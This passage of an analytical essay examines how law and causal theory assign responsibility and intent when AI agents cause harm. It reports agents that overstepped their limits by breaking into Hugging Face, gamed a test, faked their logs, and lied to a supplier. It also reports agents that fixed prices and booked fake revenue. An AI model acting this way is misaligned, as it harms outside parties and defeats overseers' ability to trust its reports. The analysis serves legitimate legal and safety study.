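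The laws describe cause using "results in", "causing" and "materially contribute", without defining them. "Materially contribute" suits a delegation chain best, because a model can contribute materially to a harm without being its main cause.

California requires a brief report that includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the same information. The question about internal use is more useful than the MIT timing field because OpenAI could have answered yes for the Hugging Face incident. But the company wouldn't have to disclose the instructions its agents had received or name the staff who had seen the message board.

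The company's knowledge mainly affects the reporting deadline. In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, the developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before the governor signed it, also sets a 72-hour limit.

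### Did the Hugging Face break-in count?

Arnold and Llerena argued in July 2026 that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to disclose the break-in. The first three categories of reportable incident require actual harm to people or property, most of it severe. That left only the deception category, which they analyzed element by element.

On the first element, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, because they tried to pass its test with stolen information. But deception is hard to define when it depends on an AI agent's intentions, and the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task. At the time, nobody had publicly reported whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. On the second element, Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably fell outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, since the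 test was meant to measure attacks on specified software, not on a real company. They considered the third element, which concerns catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. Most improvements in capability increase that risk to some degree, and an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

California officials agreed that the law didn't apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

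That answer has since become harder to defend. METR's findings, published in late August after the hearing, remove much of the doubt about deception, because they show that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to make a cheated result look honest. Mission Local adds that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The third element requires an incident only to demonstrate increased risk, not to cause a catastrophe. Some 700 agents attacked an outside company without human direction, which is at least the kind of conduct that the definition lists. Snow may still be right, because "materially increased" is vague and the damage was small, but the answer now depends almost entirely on that phrase.

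Arnold and Llerena point out that the test is also circular. A company has to decide both whether the model was deceptive and whether the incident shows greater danger before it knows whether it must report, but often nobody can tell without the information that the report is supposed to provide. Arnold and Llerena would make deception or loss of control enough to require a report, though neither would be necessary, and would add incidents that are unexpected or that reveal a security failure.

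OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it opposed before its own models broke into Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, still listed the reporting of enough information on serious incidents among the things California needed to secure. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would go further, because three of its four triggers for a critical safety incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post on the bill.

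### Europe's definition by consequence

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm that results, without requiring deception or any particular state of mind in a human or machine. In the wording that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition includes indirect causes, it can also cover harm that passes through a long delegation chain.

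In Europe, the disputes are about scope. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) points to an article of the Act that exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and ties the reporting duty to market access. The timing of an incident, which is also disputed in the MIT coding, therefore bears on whether the law applies. Well before the break-in, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) had set out arguments for and against the Act covering models that a company uses only internally.

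Reporting has been uneven so far. OpenAI filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring as a message channel. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the European Commission wouldn't say when this one arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had sent no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. It adds that the law isn't entirely clear on how serious an incident must be to require one. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was describing such cases as the first real test of the rules.

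### The case for simple fields

Short fields are useful even when they are rough. Mylius expects the number of reported incidents to grow quickly, and a language model can code thousands of them by entity and intent, which no team of lawyers could do. It can also recode old records when a taxonomy changes, so that collections with incompatible schemas become comparable. Slattery and colleagues built their fields because earlier classifications used the same words for different things. Even a rough shared vocabulary lets a regulator see, for instance, that fraud makes up a large part of the record.

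Those benefits are strongest for broad patterns. Disputes over how to code a few unusual incidents hardly change the share of deepfake scams, but they could change the findings about the 2% of incidents that occurred before deployment. That small group includes some of the incidents that worry people most.

Tight deadlines are another reason to keep the forms short. A company that has 72 hours to report, and may still be trying to stop the harm, can't be expected to work out who intended what. If the form required this, the company's lawyers would probably take over the drafting, and the government would learn less. Although they criticise the state laws, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would interfere with the response. (Whether the later record should have separate fields for each party and agent is a design question.) The state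 laws already let a developer amend its first report if it learns more, but they don't require it to.

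## Who or what caused the harm?

A coder filling in the MIT entity field has to pick one main cause, but a court doesn't have to, because in most legal settings a party can be held responsible for a whole harm even if its conduct was only one of the causes. Common-law courts, such as those of Britain and the United States, distinguish between actual cause and legal cause. An actual cause is something that in fact brought the harm about. A legal cause, also called a proximate cause, is an actual cause that the law considers close enough to the harm to count.

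### The but-for test

Judges usually test for actual cause by asking whether the victim would have suffered this harm but for the defendant's act. If the manager had typed nothing on Monday, nobody would have threatened the jam maker, so her instruction passes the test. The vendor's decision to let messages go out unread also passes if a human reader would have stopped this one. So does the jam maker's own decision to sell to the retailer. A great many things pass this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of the Spanish Armada, whose defeat probably depended on timber in Scotland and oxygen over England.

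A lack of evidence can also make the test hard to apply. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that even a well-trained AI agent sometimes makes harmful mistakes, so a victim may struggle to show that better training would have prevented this one. A deployer can reply that a human employee might have made the same mistake. Herbosch doesn't think this calls for a new body of law. A civil claimant only has to show that causation is more likely than not. Courts already face the same problem in medical cases, and some compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. Herbosch would extend that approach or shift the burden of proof, which would give companies a reason to keep good logs.

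The but-for test has a worse problem when each of several contributors could have caused the harm alone. Suppose two huntsmen fire at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed the victim. If either huntsman had not fired, the other's bullet would still have killed the victim, so by the but-for test neither caused the death. Courts reject that result. Similarly, if each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could have succeeded alone, none of the 700 would count as a cause under the test.

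The best-known repair is the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that was enough for the harm but would not have been enough without the act. One huntsman's shot, together with a loaded gun and a clear line of fire, was enough to kill, and the rest of that set would not have been enough without the shot. Each of the 700 agents counts as a cause for the same reason. The test also handles cases where one agent acts before another can. If one agent copied a private file while another was a minute behind, only the faster agent caused the copying, because the file had already been copied when the slower one arrived.

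Applying the NESS test requires knowing which conditions are generally sufficient for which outcomes. *Causation in the Law* (2005), an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by the legal scholar Tony Honoré, reports critics' objection that such knowledge is reliable mainly for inorganic physical processes and hardly at all for human decisions. It may be easier to get for AI agents, because investigators could, at least in principle, start the same agent from the same point a thousand times and count how often it attacks, which nobody can do with an employee.

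The theory gives a less firm answer about groups of people who each failed to act than about 700 agents that each did something. Suppose OpenAI would have stopped the test only if the team that saw a message board in May had explained its significance and the on-call staff had also advised a halt in June. Either failure alone would then have let the test continue, so neither was a but-for cause. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, courts mostly impose no liability in such cases, even on people who had a duty to act. Honoré takes the opposite view in his entry. He finds it intuitively clear that two contractors who each fail to deliver essential building supplies on time should both be held responsible for the delay.

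### Foreseeability and later acts

Legal cause has no precise definition. Judges say that the harm must not be too remote, freakish or coincidental, and they often ask whether the defendant could have foreseen it. Under an old maxim, no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it, so the operators of the espionage campaign could not escape responsibility by pointing to the long chain of automated steps between their orders and the break-ins. The manager intended no threat, so foreseeability matters a good deal in her case.

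Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses negligence under UK law, argues that a user can foresee the steps a task requires. A person who tells an agent to send an email can expect it to open the mail program, write the text and press send, and might be held responsible for a defamatory message. By that reasoning, the manager could foresee hard bargaining but not a made-up safety finding, which her task did not require. Herbosch sets a lower bar, arguing that the law requires only that the general category of harm be foreseeable, and that for today's AI agents it usually is. Financial loss to a supplier through a deceptive message would probably meet that standard.

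*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that such systems weaken the link between particular actions and human decisions, and that their emergent behaviour makes it unclear what a manufacturer could foresee. The argument about foreseeability is more persuasive for new kinds of misconduct than for inventing claims in a negotiation, which agents have already done in tests.

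A later act by someone else can also prevent an earlier act from being the legal cause of a harm. Hart and Honoré argued in their 1959 book on causation that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal chain. In an example from Honoré's entry, someone wrongfully blocks a path, and a walker has to go along a canal. If the walker slips and falls in, the person who blocked the path caused the injury. If a passer-by throws the walker in, most people would attribute the injury to the passer-by, although the blocked path was necessary for the injury in both cases.

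Honoré defends the rule partly because it supports people's sense of who they are. Without it, a student's exam success would belong as much to the parents, the teacher and the doctor who made it possible as to the student. Critics reply that the rule is too vague to decide hard cases. They also see no reason why the event that best explains a harm should determine who is responsible for it.

The rule helps Anthropic in the case of the espionage campaign. The operators chose their targets freely, deliberately and with full knowledge after Anthropic had released the model. That would normally make the operators, not Anthropic, the legal cause of the break-ins, unless Anthropic had a duty to guard against this specific misuse. Herbosch expects intervening acts to matter little in AI cases, because US law sometimes treats carelessly enabling another's carelessness as a wrong in itself. But that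 argument concerns a deployer's later negligence, while Hart and Honoré's rule covers deliberate acts like the operators'.

### Can an AI agent's choice break the chain?

The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out what courts require of an intervening actor. In shortened form, the actor must:

- act after the defendant and contribute significantly to the harm;
- have a motive that the defendant did not supply;
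- be highly culpable, usually through intention and sometimes through recklessness;
- act voluntarily, without coercion or a legal duty to act;
- be a responsible agent, so not a small child or an insane person.

The agent that wrote to the jam maker meets the condition on timing and significance. It fails the one on motive because it was pursuing the 15% that the manager had asked for. The Hugging Face agents come closer to meeting the motive condition if, as METR found, they attacked to hide their cheating, though even that goal came from OpenAI's test. Whether an AI agent can be culpable depends on whether it can have a state of mind. On the last condition, the entry describes the doctrine as applying to human actors, and an AI agent isn't legally a person.

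The argument for treating an AI agent's choice as a break in the chain of causation is that the choice often explains the harm best. The manager's wish for lower costs is a poor explanation of why the jam maker received a lie about glass. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) reaches a similar position through Promise Theory, which models systems whose parts make their own decisions. No part can promise anything on behalf of another, so whoever receives a request and decides what to do about it controls the outcome. Burgess gives the example of a ball, whose thrower doesn't determine whether somebody catches it. An AI agent that makes its own decisions is therefore responsible for its choices. But Burgess still holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible, so even on this account the retailer would not escape responsibility.

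But Honoré's reason for the rule hardly applies to an AI agent. The rule lets people regard their successes and failures as their own, and it's unclear whether the second agent in the glass story has any such stake. The law can also hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite, even though the dog chose to bite. If an AI agent's choice did break the chain of causation, the victim would have nobody to sue, and a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. In the espionage campaign, Claude's choice was also uninformed, because the operators had lied to it about what it was doing.

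The second view fits existing law better, but it doesn't automatically make the manager or the vendor the legal cause. If the agent's choice isn't the act of a responsible person, it is presumably an event, and freak events can also break the chain of causation. A vendor could argue that the message about glass was as unlikely as a lightning strike. The issue is then whether the message was foreseeable, and test results and earlier incidents count against the vendor.

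### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has settled part of this by statute for civil cases. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. Under the resulting *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the retailer case, the rule would apply to the laboratory, the vendor, the retailer and the manager.

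The lawmakers were mostly anticipating the autonomy defence. California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, says that nobody had yet tested it in court. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant succeeding with it, but cites an attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

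AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself. A plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Industry groups had feared that an earlier version would shut out such evidence, and the legislature added a clause to protect it. The California State Assembly analysis gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software. A car using the software speeds up at an unmarked road closure and hits a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the pedestrian would win by showing flaws in the design or testing, regardless of what the software "decided".

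The forbidden argument is hard to separate from the permitted ones. The vendor may not argue that its agent made up the glass on its own, but it may use the same facts to argue that no reasonable vendor could have foreseen such a message. The agent's independence can probably serve as evidence of what the vendor could foresee, but not as an excuse in itself. No court appears to have ruled on this yet. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, it would not be enough for OpenAI to say that no human directed the attack. The two sides would have to argue about the warnings in May and June. AB 316 doesn't help prosecutors, because it applies only to civil actions.

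### Degrees of responsibility

The law's tests sort parties into causes and non-causes, but with 700 agents it would also help to know how much each one mattered. In 2005 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause that provides a basis for measuring this. The definition uses a model M, a list of variables with equations for how they depend on one another, and a set of background circumstances u. Write φ for the harm, ¬φ for its absence, and X ← x for setting the variable X to the value x by hand. The symbol ⊨ means that a statement is true in the model. X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold.

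- **Both things happened.** In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
- **The harm depends on X in some suitable variation of the facts.** Divide the other variables into two groups, W and Z. For some values w of W and some other value x′ of X, the harm disappears: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. But if X keeps its real value, the harm still occurs, even if one makes only some of the changes to W and holds any of the variables in Z at their real values z*: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ, for every part W′ of W and every part Z′ of Z.
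- **Nothing is superfluous.** If X combines several events, no smaller combination of them meets the other conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The definition also allows changes to other facts. For the two huntsmen, let W be the second shot and suppose it was never fired. Whether the victim dies then depends on the first shot. If the second shot is restored, the victim still dies. The first shot is therefore a cause, and the second is too by the same argument.

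Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a score, called the degree of responsibility, in 2004. A party that isn't a cause scores 0. Any other party scores 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that party. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the winner's supporters scores 1.

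If any one of the 700 agents could have carried out the Hugging Face break-in alone, each agent scores 1/700, because the outcome would depend on a given agent only if the other 699 had stayed out. OpenAI's approval of the restart on July 7 scores 1, because withholding it would have prevented the run without any other change.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that a single agent would have been enough, and the agents in fact divided the work. Suppose instead that the break-in needed at least 100 agents working together. One agent then makes the difference only if exactly 99 of the other 699 take part. The other 600 must drop out, so the agent's score is 1/601. In general, if n agents took part and m were needed, each agent's score is 1/(n − m + 1).

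| Agents needed, out of 700 | Other changes required (k) | Score of each agent | Score of the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 699 | 1/700 | 1 |
| 100 | 600 | 1/601 | 1 |
| 650 | 50 | 1/51 | 1 |
| 700 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Going from one necessary agent to 100 hardly changes anything. The score climbs steeply only when nearly all the agents were needed.

A court couldn't use these scores to divide damages, because they aren't shares of a total. The agents' scores in the bottom row add up to 700. A score of 1 is also easy to get. The researchers who wrote ExploitGym would probably score 1 too, since the run couldn't have happened without their test. And the 1 is for the restart as a whole, whereas a court may ask whether the careless part of an act made the difference. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a speeding train hit by a falling tree. The train would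 have avoided the tree at other speeds, including faster ones, so breaking the speed limit was arguably not the cause. For OpenAI, the equivalent question is whether the attack would have happened if the company had first found out what the message board was for.

The scores also depend on which variables one chooses. The 700 agents weren't independent, because they ran on at most a few models and shared their training. If the research model's training is a single variable, and different training would have prevented the attack, that variable scores 1. Halpern changed the definition of a cause in 2015. Under the new version, if any one agent would have been enough for the attack to succeed, the cause is all 700 acting together and each agent is only part of it.

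The score doesn't depend on what a party knew. To account for that knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which averages the score over the situations the party thought possible, weighted by how likely the party thought each one was.

### How people assign causes

Hart and Honoré claimed that their rule follows common sense, which experiments can partly test. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with participants from Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and ability to foresee the harm. They also rated how likely the harm would have been without that party.

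| Study | Participants recruited | Version of the story | Average causality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | User sets the goal, AI chooses to hack | AI 80, user 42 |
| 2 | 159 | User orders the hack | User 82, AI 62 |
| 2 | | User sets the goal, AI chooses to hack | AI 80, user 51 |
| 2 | | AI chooses both goal and hack | AI 78, user 48 |
| 3 | 160 | AI orders a human to hack | Human 84, AI 56 |
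| 3 | | AI sets the goal, human chooses to hack | Human 93, AI 27 |
| 5 | 160 | User orders the hack; the AI has two parts | User 89, acting part 57, language model 52 |
| 5 | | User sets the goal; the AI has two parts | Acting part 78, language model 69, user 25 |

(Some sample sizes and averages for the second and third studies differ slightly within the paper, but not by enough to change the pattern.)

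When the AI system chose the means, participants saw the user as less of a cause, much as Hart and Honoré's rule would suggest if it applied to AI. The user's rating fell from 82 to 51, so participants saw the causal chain as weakened but not broken. Whether the AI also chose the goal made no significant difference.

In the role-swapped study, a human who chose to hack got a higher rating than an AI that made the same choice, and an AI that had only asked for money got a lower rating than a human who had done so. A human's free choice may reduce the ratings of earlier parties more than an AI's does, but the lower rating could also be because an AI, not a human, asked for the money. None of the five studies had one human instructing another.

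When the user ordered the hack, the participants rated the user 20 points higher than the AI on causality, even though they thought the harm was about equally unlikely without the user as without the AI. So they weren't simply applying the but-for test either.

The fourth study, with 160 more participants, added the system's developer. In one version, the user ordered the hack, and the developer had released the system although its own tests showed that it could attack banks. Participants rated the developer and the user as similarly causal. In the other version, the user asked only for money, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated this developer about as causal as the AI. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings compared with the second study, and the drop was significant when the user had asked only for money. The AI's ratings were largely unchanged.

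Splitting the AI into a language model and a part that acts similarly lowered the user's rating, from 51 to 25 when the user set only the goal. Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups in these comparisons separately, and the later groups were older on average, so the exact drop is uncertain. But if the effect is real, a jury that heard about two AI agents would see the retail manager as less of a cause than a jury that heard about "the system" would.

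Real jurors also have to leave the AI out when they divide fault, since it can't be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the AI's share of the fault. They taught 199 Americans simplified legal tests of fault, including the but-for test, and gave each two cases of accidental harm involving AI. About 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. The participants then learned that an AI system is not a legal person, and divided the fault again among the victim, the user and the deployer.

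In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user when the AI dropped out, instead of all going to the deployer. Much of this is expected, because everyone's percentage tends to rise when one party drops out. But in 26 of the 95 verdicts where the comparison was possible, the victim or the user got more than a proportional increase would give them. One participant had assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim had 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%.

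In California, a victim's own fault reduces their compensation, and AB 316 leaves that rule in place. The vendor couldn't blame its agent for the message about glass, but it could still argue that the jam maker should have asked to see the test results before signing. Some jurors might then shift part of the agent's share of the blame to the jam maker.

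## Can an AI agent act with intent, and what would show it?

The agent that wrote to the jam maker could break the chain of causation only if it was culpable, and culpability usually requires intention or at least recklessness. Investigators can find behaviour organised around a goal, even though they can't inspect the agent and find a wish to frighten a small supplier. Some lawyers and computer scientists propose inferring intent from that behaviour, without making any claim about inner experience. This is called functional intent.

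### Whether the law needs the agent's intent

Ayres and Balkin deny that current AI agents have intentions as humans do, but they think the law doesn't need agents to have them. A court can ascribe intent to an agent by presuming that actors intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, given what they know. Or it can ignore intent and hold the people and companies behind the agent to a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care or strict liability (liability without fault).

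Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. An American public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Nobody can prove that about a language model. But the rule exists to protect people's liberty and to keep them from being scared out of public debate, and neither concern applies to a program. Ayres and Balkin would instead treat the false statement like a defect in a product that several firms helped to make, and ask whether those firms took precautions, such as filters. If Scott Shambaugh sued over the blog post that an AI agent wrote about him, the trial would then be about what precautions the operator and the developer took, and the agent's apparent grudge would hardly matter.

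A standard of reasonable care disadvantages some victims. Under it, a vendor that took sensible precautions owes the jam maker nothing, however deliberate the lie about the glass looks. The jam maker's loss is also purely financial, and common-law courts often restrict claims for careless conduct that causes only financial loss. Fraud claims have no such restriction, but they require a knowing falsehood, so the jam maker has a reason to argue that a person or the agent itself lied on purpose.

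Gervais and Nay would let the law treat an AI agent as acting with intent for some purposes. They argue that courts have always used legal intent to decide which promises bind, how much blame is due and which risks call for extra care, rather than to describe what goes on in a mind. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case in which a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later insisted that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious to the buyer. American statutes on electronic contracts go further and allow software to make a contract that no human reviews. The intent comes from the decision to deploy the software.

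The philosopher John Searle argued that whatever meaning a computer's states have is borrowed from the people who designed it. Gervais and Nay answer that the law has never required intent to originate with the entity that holds it, since a company's intent is also borrowed from people.

Gervais and Nay's argument is stronger for contracts than for crimes. In the farm case, Zehmer's private thoughts were irrelevant because the buyer was entitled to rely on appearances. A jury in a murder trial also considers outward conduct, but to find out what the defendant actually had in mind, and the defendant can win by showing that appearances were misleading. Gervais and Nay partly concede this. They advise against attributing criminal intent to an AI system itself, because punishment presupposes somebody who can be morally blamed. In criminal cases, they use the agent's behaviour as evidence of what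 its deployers should have expected.

### Persistence and bluffing

Where functional intent does count, Gervais and Nay propose weighing several factors rather than applying a single test. Autonomy, persistence towards a goal and initiative are prominent among these factors, since courts already treat such behaviour as a sign of purpose in people. Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave this way.

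In the first, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the environment kept breaking. Software components were missing, permissions failed, another program occupied the connection the server needed, and configuration files became corrupted halfway through. The order and severity of these failures were randomised across fifty trials. The agent almost never simply repeated a command that had failed. It changed its approach, often referring to earlier failures, and in some trials it switched programming languages. It never replaced its goal with a different or easier one in any of the fifty trials, even when it gave up. Oddly, the agent finished most often when all four kinds of failure were active at once. Gervais and Nay suggest that it had to start afresh because small fixes could not work, but with fifty trials spread over several levels of severity, the result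 could also be chance.

The second experiment was the set of 100 licensing negotiations in which agents invented budget ceilings. One agent had to keep costs down, stay flexible and obtain the source code. The other had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a contract template or advice on tactics. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half of the permitted rounds, and the contracts contained terms found in neither side's instructions. The agents also sometimes took positions against their immediate objectives to get a wider deal.

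Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their controlled settings don't represent all AI systems and that the results don't address consciousness or moral agency. The study has other limits. They don't name the model they tested. Anthropic's Claude Code designed and ran most of the work and made the first evaluation of the results. They offer this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also means that an AI system graded behaviour much like its own. Zero changes of goal in fifty trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The agents at Hugging Face, which had days to work and other agents to talk to, did take on new goals.

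A larger difficulty is that persistence shows intent only towards the assigned goal. An agent that tries six ways of building a server is trying to build a server. The bluffs would be more relevant to a court, but they are ambiguous. Human negotiators often invent budget ceilings, and a model trained on human writing might imitate them without the bluff being part of any plan. Distinguishing a planned bluff from an imitated one requires knowing what the agent would have done if the bluff had been pointless.

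### Intent as a counterfactual

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds a definition on that idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome by its act if some other act would have been just as good for it, had that other act also been guaranteed to lead to the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, and it does. He would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, so he intends to get the money. But he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

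In symbols, let a be the act, a′ an alternative, O the outcome, and U a number for how well things go by the agent's own goal. Leaving out some refinements, the agent intended O if, for some available a′,

E(U | a) ≤ E(U | a′, with O fixed as a would have made it),

where E is the average over whatever the agent is unsure about. Sometimes it takes several outcomes together to make a′ as good as a. In that case the agent intended all of them, provided that the set contains nothing superfluous. This proviso keeps side effects out. Somebody who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax doesn't thereby intend to receive the charity's newsletter.

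In the retailer case, suppose that U for the second agent is 1 if the jam maker accepts 15% by Friday and 0 otherwise. As far as the agent can tell, the message about glass will work, so it scores 1. A polite request will work only with a supplier that already believes the retailer has found glass. The table shows what the polite request would score if one outcome were settled in advance.

| Outcome settled in advance | Score of the polite request | Result |
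|---|---|---|
| The jam maker accepts 15% by Friday | 1 | Intended, as the goal |
| The jam maker believes the retailer found glass | 1 | Intended, as a means |
| The jam maker loses money on every jar | 0 | Not intended |

So the agent intended the deception but did not intend the price to be ruinous. The loss in the last row is distinct from the discount, even though it is more or less the discount seen from the jam maker's side. If the jam maker had started losing money because sugar became more expensive, that would not have helped the agent meet its target. The agent would have accepted a discount that left the jam maker in profit.

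This matches what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent covers side effects that the actor was almost certain would occur, and the *Model Penal Code* classes it as knowledge. If the agent's files included the jam maker's accounts, which showed a margin of 6%, the agent had the information it needed to foresee the losses. A court willing to apply the Code's categories to an AI agent could then find purpose as to the lie and knowledge as to the losses.

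The same definition gives a different result for the manager. She wouldn't have typed her sentence if all the suppliers had already agreed to cut their prices, so she intended the savings. But she would still have typed it if the jam maker had already believed in the glass, so that false belief was not part of her reason for acting, even though the agent used it to get her what she wanted.

What an agent intends depends on what it believes, even if the belief is false. The Hugging Face agents attacked partly to get around a check that OpenAI never ran, but they could still intend to get around it because they believed it was part of the test. Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intends an outcome, its decision is an actual cause (by Halpern's definition) of that outcome within the agent's own picture of the world. An earlier account by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner lacked this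 property. In it, an agent intends an outcome if it means to influence the matter in question and the outcome is the best that its policy could bring. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a video app that earns most when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. The app can't make anyone fall asleep, yet on the earlier account it intends the viewing that happens when someone does, and not the viewing it gets by showing addictive clips.

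The inequality can't be applied until someone specifies U, which describes what the agent was after, and that is usually what is in dispute. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second, behavioural version that needs no U. It tests whether the agent behaves differently when the outcome is settled in advance. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason. The two versions provably agree for an agent that always does what is best for its goal and never changes course without a gain. No real system fits that description exactly, and the behavioural version is also easy to pass. Even a thermostat passes it, because it stops heating a room that is already warm. Ward and colleagues say that the behavioural version suits a system better the more the system resembles a rational agent.

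They apply it to an agent that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. The agent seemed to be after the coin. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the far right, so the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route.

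The results for GPT-4, now an old model, were mostly sensible. Told to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at yellow fruit and stopped once the user had said the word. One result, however, was badly misleading. GPT-4 agreed to translate instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Most likely, the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was, though a naive reading would take the refusal to show that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user about explosives. It is hard to establish one fact in a conversation without revealing others.

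### Misconduct that nobody asked for

The easiest way to explain away an agent's apparent intent is to point to its instructions. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment that removed this explanation. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with Andon Labs, had 20 commercial models each run a simulated vending machine business for a year and maximise its profit. They neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbade it. The agents refused refunds, claiming that defects were normal variation, and cited company policies that didn't exist. Some agents fixed prices in the runs where four of them shared a market and could email one another. Three formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices and called it a "declaration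 of war".

Soltes concluded that the misconduct "was deliberately done by agents to maximize profitability," and added that the reasoning logs can sometimes be read as resembling mens rea. This seems right for the cartel, at least in the functional sense, because agreeing on prices, policing the agreement and retaliating are hard to describe as anything but pursuing a goal. But intent also depends on belief. An agent that believed it was playing a game would have intended to cheat a character in the game, not a real customer.

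The refunds are harder to classify. The agents paid a fee for the text they generated, including their reasoning, and some went from weighing each request to dismissing most of them, often without reading them. If a customer complained in month nine, there would be no reasoning about that complaint to examine. If there was an intent, the agent formed it months earlier, when it concluded that considering refunds wasn't worth the cost.

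*CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated economy of coffee firms, comes closer to the counterfactual test because it varies what a trick can achieve. Two agents running GPT-6 Astra each managed a roaster whose board judged it only on revenue. They sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so that each could book $30,000 in sales. When the target was net income, they did the same under accounting rules that let such a swap raise profit on paper. If an agent stops making the swap when the rules no longer let it raise paper profit, it was making the swap for that profit.

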